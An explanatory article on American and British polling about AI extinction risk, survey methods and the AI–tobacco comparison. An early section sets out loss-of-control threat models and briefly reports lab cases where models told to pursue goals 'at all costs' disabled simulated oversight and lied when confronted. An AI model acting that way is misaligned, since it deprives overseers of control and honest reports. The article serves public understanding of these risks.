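# Public Opinion on AI Extinction Risk and the Comparison of AI Companies with the Tobacco Industry

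## What the surveys and the tobacco comparison are about

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Founders of computing, including Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, worried that humans could lose control of machines, but for decades mostly specialists shared this worry. Pollsters now ask the public about the risk, and AI researchers answer surveys on how likely extinction is.

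A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An insider is a current or former employee or executive of such a company. Some insiders have said publicly that AI might kill everyone. One of them, the researcher Jacob Coxon, gave this warning when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Critics and some executives have compared the AI industry with the tobacco companies, which knew that cigarettes killed people and denied it.

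### How AI could kill everyone

Most accounts involve either misuse or loss of control.

Misuse, in which someone who wants to do enormous harm uses AI to supply the skill they lack, is the easier risk to picture. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists the usual fears that AI could make it much easier to design biological weapons, launch devastating cyberattacks or cripple critical infrastructure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the AI may be doing just what its makers built it to do when this happens.

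*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, this requires that the systems are capable enough to undermine human control, that they tend to use their capabilities that way, and that people deploy them where they can do damage, for example with access to cloud computing or the power grid.

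The usual explanation for why a machine might undermine its operators is misalignment, meaning that the system's goals conflict with what its developers or users wanted. Developers train a modern AI model instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so they can't fully predict what it will learn. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same location. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Observers had thought the agent was learning to collect the coin, but it had learned to go to that location.

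Missing a coin is harmless, but the worry is that a system more capable than the people supervising it could make the same kind of mistake. Such a system might find that extra resources, more freedom of action and staying switched on all help with whatever it is trying to do. People who want to switch it off would then be in its way. This could happen even if the system didn't hate them and wasn't conscious. Sienicki and Sienicki make this conditional argument their central point, but they say it doesn't follow that every capable AI will seek power or resist its operators.

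There is some laboratory evidence for the early steps. Bengio and colleagues report that models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements when confronted. In February 2026, they judged that AI systems could not yet work alone long or reliably enough to cause a real loss of control. That judgment quickly became dated. By September, Axios was describing "breathtaking leaps" over a single year in autonomy, cyber capability, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Many researchers find this last ability especially frightening, because AI that improves AI could produce systems beyond their creators' control before anyone understood what was happening.

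Even so, losing control of an AI system would not by itself kill everyone. People live almost everywhere, in very different conditions, and some would survive most disasters. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction therefore has to explain how the harm would spread, why attempts to stop it would fail, and why no group of survivors would last. Sienicki and Sienicki maintain that each step needs its own evidence, and that good evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

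Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. He writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that nuclear war probably wouldn't cause extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. The team still considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, with isolated communities as the main obstacle. They didn't consider ordinary climate change an extinction threat, but they thought that deliberately mass-producing much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

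Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep operating once there were no people left to support it. They thought this would be very hard, but that it wasn't absurd to say it could happen.

An exercise like this probably can't settle much more than that. It covered dangers that people already know about, so it reveals little about the technologies a superhuman AI might invent, which the most pessimistic forecasts rely on. The team also did not consider whether an AI would ever try. Experts disagree on the wider question. Bengio and colleagues cite some who find human extinction plausible and others who expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

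### Extinction, existential catastrophe and lesser harms

An existential catastrophe is either extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Sienicki and Sienicki describe two kinds that leave people alive. One is a collapse of civilization from which the survivors can never recover. The other is permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any meaningful influence over civilization's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster if people gradually handed decisions to AI systems, stayed healthy and prosperous throughout, and later found that they couldn't take those decisions back.

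The word "permanent" matters in these definitions. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would be the worst event in recorded history, but if the survivors rebuilt, it would be neither extinction nor an existential catastrophe.

Most of the harms that people associate with AI are far smaller than extinction. Criminals already use it for scams, fraud and blackmail. Job loss is perhaps the most familiar worry, and Bengio and colleagues treat it separately from loss of control, as a "systemic" risk that comes from how society adopts the technology. They cite an estimate that around 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, meaning it can perform or assist with some of their tasks. Economists disagree about whether employment will fall as a result, and by how much. The harm could be very large, but a government can support people who have lost their work, and a later government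 can change course, whereas no one could correct the mistake after extinction.

These categories are easy to blur in conversation. People in the field like to quote their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI ending in catastrophe. Axios describes "doom" as a catch-all for several different paths, so two people with the same p(doom) may have different outcomes in mind.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

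On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that does research and advocacy, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* for experts and public figures to sign. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." A short preamble explains that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that the statement is meant to make this easier.

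*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release. They included the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, also signed. Other signatories included Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer.

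The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and was the third winner of that Turing Award, was among those who did not sign. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so there is little reason to doubt that the people listed meant to sign.

What the signers agreed to is less clear. The sentence contains no probability, no date, no explanation of how AI would cause extinction, and no request to stop building AI. People who put the risk at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent could both sign in good conscience. These omissions were deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was meant to unite people who disagreed about the specific risks and remedies, and that a menu of 30 proposals would have diluted the message.

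It was still strange for these people to sign the May statement, because companies that sell a hazardous product usually have a strong incentive to play down the hazard. Here, as Roose put it, the makers argued that a technology they were building, and in many cases racing to build faster than their competitors, posed grave risks and needed tighter regulation. Two months earlier, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models had drawn more than 1,000 signatures, but few came from the leading AI companies. Hendrycks described the May statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then expressed such worries only in private.

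Axios later used an analogy to convey how this sounds to an outsider. If Boeing's head of safety told passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe, the passengers would presumably want to know why Boeing was building it.

In 2023, some sceptics responded to the warnings by arguing that AI was too immature to threaten anyone's existence and that biased or incorrect answers were the more pressing problem. CBS News reported that some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of overhyping AI's risks to help Anthropic's reputation and business, while Amodei maintains that the concerns are genuine.

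### Why surveys bear on the tobacco comparison

The tobacco comparison depends on what the makers of a dangerous product know, what they say about it, and what the public ends up believing. Internal documents, resignations and public statements are evidence of the companies' knowledge and conduct, but they can't show what the public believes. The main evidence on that comes from surveys. An accusation of concealment would have some support if most people had never heard that AI might kill them, or thought that experts had dismissed the idea. If most people already believe it, the companies aren't keeping the public ignorant of that particular danger, whatever else they are doing.

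Critics can also compare AI companies with tobacco companies without claiming that AI could cause extinction. Guest (2026) argues in *We've been here before!* that AI companies are lying to sell products, as companies have done many times before, and that there is good reason to think they do it knowingly. The 2023 statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry denies all danger, but it doesn't answer a charge like Guest's, because a company can mislead people about what its product does today while talking openly about what a future version might do.

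### How pollsters choose whom to ask

The value of a survey depends heavily on how the pollster found the people who answered. For a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random, so that each member of the population has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers, many of whom joined through online advertisements or websites that offer rewards for answering questions. The pollster selects respondents from the pool and weights their answers to match the population. If the sample has too few young men, for example, each young man's answers count for more.

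Real surveys don't fit these definitions exactly. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) explains that American pollsters typically build a probability-based panel by drawing home addresses or telephone numbers at random. They know the chance of picking each address but not the chance that the person living there will agree to join.

Random selection still seems to help a good deal. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a test in which 29,937 American adults answered the same questions in the summer of 2021, through three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples. Researchers compared the answers with 28 benchmarks, mostly from high-quality government data. The probability-based panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The opt-in samples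 overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points, but they did well on how people had voted in the 2020 presidential election. The probability-based panels overstated turnout in that election by 8 or 9 points. The type of sample is therefore a rough guide to accuracy, and the topic matters too. Surveys of belief in AI extinction can't be checked this way, because there is no official tally of that belief.

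A poll's margin of error, often given as "plus or minus three points", measures how far a result could be off purely because of which people the pollster happened to draw at random. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give a certain answer, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 3 points with 1,000 people and an even split. If the pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the results would land within that distance of the true figure. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

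The margin of error formula assumes random selection, which is why the polling firm Researchscape says a theoretical margin of sampling error does not apply to its online surveys. Even for a random sample, the margin covers only error from chance differences in who is selected. Hot Air's *when you hear the margin of error is plus or minus three* (2016) gives the example of a telephone survey, which misses everyone without a phone. Calling more numbers shrinks the margin of error but still leaves those people out.

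## What the public says about AI and human extinction

In April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned, if at all, they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent were somewhat concerned, a total of 46 percent.

YouGov's earlier questions may have made a concerned answer seem the sensible one. This question was the last of three. The first asked how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence, and the second asked about a pause, mentioning technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity".

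YouGov responded to the criticism by running the poll again with 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April. It dropped the question about intelligence, moved the question about a pause after the extinction questions, and listed AI alongside eight other things that might end humanity. It also let respondents answer that AI could not possibly do so. Ten percent chose that answer, and YouGov asked only the others how concerned they were. The result barely changed, with 18 percent very concerned and 28 percent somewhat concerned, so the questions that came first in the original poll probably hadn't caused its result.

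AI ranked fifth on the longer list of possible causes of human extinction. Sixty-six percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and the same share were concerned about a world war. A pandemic (53 percent) and climate change (52 percent) also ranked above AI. Slightly fewer people were concerned about an act of God than about AI, and a quarter were concerned about an alien invasion.

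Before naming any causes, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race in general, and 43 percent were concerned, fewer than the 46 percent concerned about AI alone. This is odd, because anyone worried that AI will end the human race should also be worried that the human race will end. Naming a cause apparently makes people more worried, which probably accounts for some of the 46 percent.

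Sixty percent of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. Concern was also higher among people who often used AI tools (63 percent) than among people who never did (37 percent). Frequent users tend to be young, so age, rather than familiarity with AI, could explain much of this difference.

For the smaller poll, YouGov drew a random sample of Americans from a large Census Bureau survey and picked similar people from its opt-in panel. Because the panel's members are volunteers, their views may differ from those of the general public.

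In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55 percent picked nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic. Around March 2026, YouGov repeated its 2023 question with "a technology" in place of AI, and 41 percent were concerned, lower than in 2023. AI is a technology, so the broader question should in principle have drawn at least as much concern. The drop looks like another case of people worrying more when a pollster names the threat, so it isn't evidence that fear of AI had fallen.

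### Liberals became more worried and conservatives did not

In 2023, similar shares of liberals (42 percent) and conservatives (45 percent) were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be due to chance. A typical national poll has about a thousand respondents, and even if only 300 were liberals, the margin of error for that group would be about 6 points. The one-point drop among conservatives could easily be due to chance.

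Other polls from the same month also found a partisan divide, though its size depended on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September. Politico's poll asked about the destruction of humanity and found a smaller gap: 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that the two groups were equally likely to think that AI was "almost certain" to wipe everyone out. Fear of extinction is therefore not limited to liberals. More than four in ten conservatives are concerned, about the same share as in 2023.

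It is less clear why only liberals' views changed, but one clue comes from Engagious (2026), which tested messages about AI on the public. In the first round, it tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. If executives' warnings mostly persuade liberals, three years of such warnings could have produced roughly the pattern YouGov found.

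Another possible reason is that Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and presented AI as an economic and technological priority. People often take their view of an unfamiliar issue from politicians they already support. Both explanations are guesses. Neither the message tests nor the polls followed the same people over time, so they can't show what changed anyone's mind.

### The polls of autumn 2026

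Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September 2026. Within days, Amodei published an essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, which Musk and Altman endorsed. Several pollsters then asked Americans about AI, most while the story was still in the news.

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. These add up to 63 percent, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore.

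How alarming these results are depends on how one interprets the 26 percent of Americans who saw a "moderate" risk, since one person might use that word for a 5 percent chance and another for a 50 percent chance. Another 37 percent saw a significant risk or thought extinction almost certain. When the magazine The Argument asked voters whether AI was likely to cause extinction, only about a quarter thought so.

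CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in the network's poll, published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were optimistic about AI's contribution to science and concerned about jobs, and were more pessimistic than optimistic overall. This result doesn't measure belief in extinction, because someone can worry that AI will harm people without believing it will kill everyone.

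The highest figure came from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September. It found that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Fear may well have grown in the three years between YouGov's 46 percent and this 73 percent, especially given what happened among liberals, but the two figures can't show by how much because the polls asked different questions. YouGov asked whether AI *will* end the human race, and Quinnipiac asked whether it *could potentially threaten* human survival. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but improbable has much more reason to express concern in answer to Quinnipiac's question.

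The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, asked about the pace of AI rather than its dangers. It interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly.

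AP-NORC reports a margin of error of 2.9 points and Politico reports 2.2, though AP-NORC interviewed slightly more people. Politico's figure is what the formula for a simple random sample gives for 2,064 people, so it evidently leaves out the extra uncertainty that weighting adds. AP-NORC's figure is larger than the formula gives, presumably because it includes that uncertainty. AP-NORC's poll is probably more trustworthy despite its wider margin, since AP-NORC also recruits its panel at random.

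| Poll | When and who | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023, 20,810 US adults | AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% concerned |
| YouGov | 7–11 April 2023, 1,000 US adult citizens | The same, with different questions before it | 46% concerned |
| YouGov | About March 2026, Americans | "A technology" will cause the end of the human race | 41% concerned |
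| YouGov | September 2026, Americans | AI ending humanity | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned |
| Politico, via The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 US adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026, Americans | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most worried |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026, US adults | Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |
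| AP-NORC, via Labow | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 US adults | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast |

### Before and after the September warnings

Politico's poll began just after the resignation and Amodei's essay, and the AP-NORC and Economist polls came later. Quinnipiac presented its poll as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", so its interviews very likely came afterwards too. These polls therefore all measured opinion at an unusual time. Comparing answers to the same question from the same pollster, shortly before and shortly after the warnings, would help show whether the warnings changed public opinion.

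Quinnipiac comes closest, with a question about daily life. In September, 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34 percent thought the reverse. Quinnipiac describes this as little changed from its poll of 30 March. The warnings don't seem to have made people much more pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives. They could still have made people more afraid of extinction, because someone who finds a chatbot useful at work can also believe that a later system might be lethal.

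By contrast, the title of YouGov's September poll for The Economist describes concerns as "rising quickly", which suggests that the warnings, or something else that happened around then, did have an effect. Both findings can be true if people became more worried about AI's dangers in general but didn't change their opinion of what it does for them personally.

The nearest earlier poll on the pace of AI is from a different organisation, Pew Research Center, which surveyed American adults on 17–23 February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent chose "too quickly", 19 percent thought the pace about right and 2 percent chose "too slowly". AP-NORC's figure for "too quickly" in September was almost identical, at 64 percent, but 16 percent of Pew's respondents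 chose "not sure", while nearly all of AP-NORC's picked one of the three speeds. Among Pew's respondents who gave an opinion, 75 percent thought AI was moving too quickly. These results show no sign of a jump after September.

The parties seem to have moved apart on this question. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In September, AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. The pollsters used different panels and wording, which probably explains some of the increase. The gap may also have widened because Democrats heard the calls for a slowdown as a warning, while Republicans heard them as an argument against Trump, who opposed slowing down because he thought China would gain an advantage.

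Before September, Americans were already far more likely to be concerned than excited about AI. Pew has asked for several years whether the spread of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June, 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent more excited. The figures a year earlier were 50 and 10 percent, so the change is too small to mean much. That spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how they felt about advances in AI, and their answers included "cautious" (54 percent), "concerned" (47 percent) and "skeptical" (38 percent).

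Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, found that Americans' attitudes to AI had worsened after improving for two years, most sharply among young adults. This fits AP-NORC's finding that people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than people over 60. It fits less well with YouGov's poll from the end of May, in which 28 percent of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18 percent of older people. Young people's views may have changed over the summer, or the two polls' results may simply conflict.

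The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania may provide a cleaner test. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to the same core questions from February–March and June–July 2026, from a probability-based panel of about 1,300 people each time. If the center asks those questions again, it can compare the new results with two sets from before the warnings.

### Outside the United States

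British opinion of AI also appears to have become more negative. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in the week of the September warnings. A few months earlier, on 16–22 April, King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in the United Kingdom. Forty-one percent agreed that they were afraid of AI, 48 percent would rather avoid AI-based technologies, and 24 percent thought AI was positive for humanity.

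The 41 percent isn't comparable with the American figures on extinction, because King's College didn't ask people why they were afraid of AI. They could be worried about their jobs, their children's schooling or fraud. The survey is better evidence that Britons share Americans' unease about AI than that they expect AI to kill them.

### Misuse or AI acting on its own

Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent autonomous agents. Two percent volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity.

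Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse. Quinnipiac's poll doesn't quite support that, because people had to choose between misuse and AI acting on its own. Someone who feared both, but misuse slightly more, would have given the same answer as someone who dismissed the idea of rogue machines. CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, so many of those who chose misuse presumably worry about autonomous AI too.

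Still, misuse came out ahead in a month when the news was full of rogue agents. Misuse may be easier to picture, whereas the most familiar version of an AI that turns on humanity comes from a film. For Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), the Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, about its poll. He brought up *The Terminator* himself, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

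### What people want done

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the other options in the poll. When Politico gave people two options, 48 percent agreed that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent preferred to continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, which 47 percent chose. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

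These results probably reflect much the same public opinion. Politico's poll offered a choice between a pause and full speed, and many people who would like AI companies to go more slowly will pick the pause. When a poll offers "slow down", they choose that instead. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it. So a headline that half the country wants a pause accurately reflects the question Politico asked, but it probably overstates how many people would choose a pause over something milder.

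By contrast, changing the arguments around the question made little difference when YouGov tried it in April 2023. In its first poll that month, 69 percent had supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 13 percent had opposed it. In the follow-up poll, YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question:

- The plain version had no arguments for or against, and 57 percent supported a pause.
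- The original version cited the technology leaders' letter and their fears, and 61 percent supported a pause.
- The balanced version added critics who thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research, and 60 percent supported a pause.

With about 330 people per version, differences of 3 or 4 points could easily be due to chance. The drop from 69 percent is larger. YouGov ran its first poll shortly after the letter appeared, so some of the enthusiasm may have faded as the news coverage did. The same could happen to the answers people gave in September 2026.

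Support for caution is high in other polls too. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proven it safe. A Fox News poll of voters that December had a similar result, so the finding does not rest only on a campaign group's poll. Eight in ten favoured careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred to move rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October 2026 on a survey in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

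Independent safety standards are more popular than either a pause or a slowdown. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet such standards even if it slowed development, and 9 percent opposed this. Ninety-one percent thought it very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails. Before the warnings, in February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens and found that 65 percent, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

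Fear of extinction can't fully explain this support. More people supported the standards (86 percent) than were concerned about AI threatening human survival (73 percent), so at least 13 percent of Americans, nearly half of those who weren't concerned, still wanted standards. Engagious found more directly that people supported all six policies it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Strong support for regulation is therefore poor evidence that voters believe AI could kill them, and a politician who wants to regulate AI may not need to persuade them that it could.

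About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Similar shares of Republicans and Democrats put a high priority on human control, but Republicans cared more about competing with China.

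People agree much less about who should be in charge. Fox News found voters divided among the technology industry (28 percent), state governments (26 percent), Congress (24 percent) and the president (11 percent). In AP-NORC's poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21 percent the Republicans, while 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

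### Trust in the companies' leaders

Many Americans have to rely on someone else's judgment about AI. In March 2026, 53 percent said they knew just some or hardly anything about it (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The people who build frontier AI know the most about it, but most of the public doesn't trust their leaders. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45 percent had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent had not much, 21 percent had some, and 3 percent had a lot.

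About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe their own warnings, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make the products seem more powerful or important. This is consistent with the distrust found in the other poll, because a person can accept that an executive is sincerely afraid of a product and, for that reason, distrust the executive's decision to keep building it.

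In the comparison with tobacco, the autumn polls make it hard to argue that AI companies had kept Americans unaware that AI might destroy humanity. The polls can't show whether the companies hide particular facts about their models, because people can't tell pollsters which facts they have never heard.

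## What an answer about extinction measures

Estimates of how many Americans take AI extinction seriously vary widely, and Quinnipiac's 73 percent is one of them. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 percent of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that 6 percent listed AI among their top two issues. The American research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that 4 percent of adults considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction.

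The results differ so much largely because the pollsters asked about different things. Concern is how troubled people say they are by a possibility, and perceived likelihood is how probable they think it is. Rank is where people place AI among the threats that could end humanity. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they rank their concerns or decide how to vote. A headline about how many people "fear" AI could be based on any of these measures.

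| What the pollster measured | Poll | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September 2026 | US adults | 73% concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |
| Perceived likelihood | The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% think extinction from AI is likely |
| Salience | The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 6% put AI in their top two issues |
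| Rank | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | 4% think AI is the likeliest cause of extinction |

### How all four figures can be true

A voter might put the chance of AI killing everyone this century at 10 percent. That is enough to worry her, so she tells Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned. But she wouldn't call a 10 percent chance "likely", so she isn't in The Argument's 27 percent. She thinks nuclear war is a bit more probable, so she names that as the most likely cause of extinction, and she votes on the price of groceries. Her answers are consistent, yet she counts towards the highest figure and none of the others.

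Nearly all the people who think extinction likely still leave AI off their list of priorities. According to The Argument, 25 percent of voters thought extinction likely and didn't put AI in their top two issues. That leaves about 2 percent who thought it likely and did put AI in their top two, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among all other voters, the share was about one in 18. Rounding makes both ratios approximate, but people who expected extinction were apparently hardly any more likely to prioritise AI. Most of the 6 percent of voters who prioritised it must have had another reason, such as jobs.

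Voters treat other threats to humanity in much the same way. In June 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue in a few words. Thirty-four percent named the economy, and AI wasn't among the dozen categories in the results. One percent named climate change, although 34 percent of adults had picked it as a likely cause of extinction in YouGov's August 2025 poll.

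Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States, would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the ruling was overturned. If the comparison holds, the 6 percent is a poor guide to how people would vote after an AI disaster. Jain says it is too soon to know the political implications.

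The dates also matter, because The Argument finished its survey three months before the September warnings and Quinnipiac published its poll after them. Rethink Priorities' 4 percent is more than three years old and may well be too low now. In August 2025, YouGov let adults choose up to three likely causes of extinction, and 16 percent picked "robots / artificial intelligence." Anyone who thought AI was the most likely cause would presumably have picked it, so the share who thought so was probably no higher than 16 percent at the time.

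### What "concerned" can mean

In 2023, YouGov asked people "how concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility" that AI will end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people could take this to be about how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel, or some mixture. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny could still answer "very concerned" because the outcome would be so bad.

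People's answers about likelihood and concern can differ widely. In the same YouGov poll, 62 percent of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42 percent were concerned about it. Presumably some believers expect God to end the world and aren't troubled by it. For AI the two figures were close, at 44 percent for likelihood and 46 percent for concern, but the people who thought extinction was likely weren't necessarily the same people who were concerned.

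Rethink Priorities asked about worry and likelihood separately in its April 2023 poll. When asked how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society, 72 percent of respondents said only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10 percent said a lot or more. Nine percent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 10 years, and 22 percent thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years.

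That 22 percent is half of YouGov's 44 percent from the same month. YouGov set no deadline, so its respondents could count a catastrophe a thousand years away. The answer options also differed. Rethink Priorities let people answer "slightly likely", and some who chose it would probably have told YouGov "somewhat likely".

Asking for a number avoids vague words like these, but the result then depends on which summary figure is reported. On 2–3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was around 1 percent, and 13 percent of people said there was no chance. The median was 15 percent, and the mean was 26 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. A journalist could truthfully report that the typical American sees a 1 percent chance of extinction, or that Americans on average see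 a 26 percent chance. Rethink Priorities also cautions that respondents may not fully grasp what their percentages imply.

People may also hide what they think, for fear of sounding unhinged or naive. To check for this, Rethink Priorities asked its April respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18 percent and the median 13 percent, while 9 percent said they thought so themselves. Some respondents may have understated their own belief, or they may have overestimated how many others held it.

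### Answer lists, agreement and descriptions of AI

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its substance. How people are allowed to answer can have a large effect. When Rethink Priorities let people choose only one cause of extinction, 4 percent chose AI. When YouGov let them choose up to three in 2025, 16 percent did. When YouGov asked about each of nine threats separately in 2023, 44 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. Opinion may have changed between 2023 and 2025, but much of the difference comes from the format, because someone who thinks nuclear war is slightly more likely than AI to cause extinction won't choose AI if they can choose only one cause.

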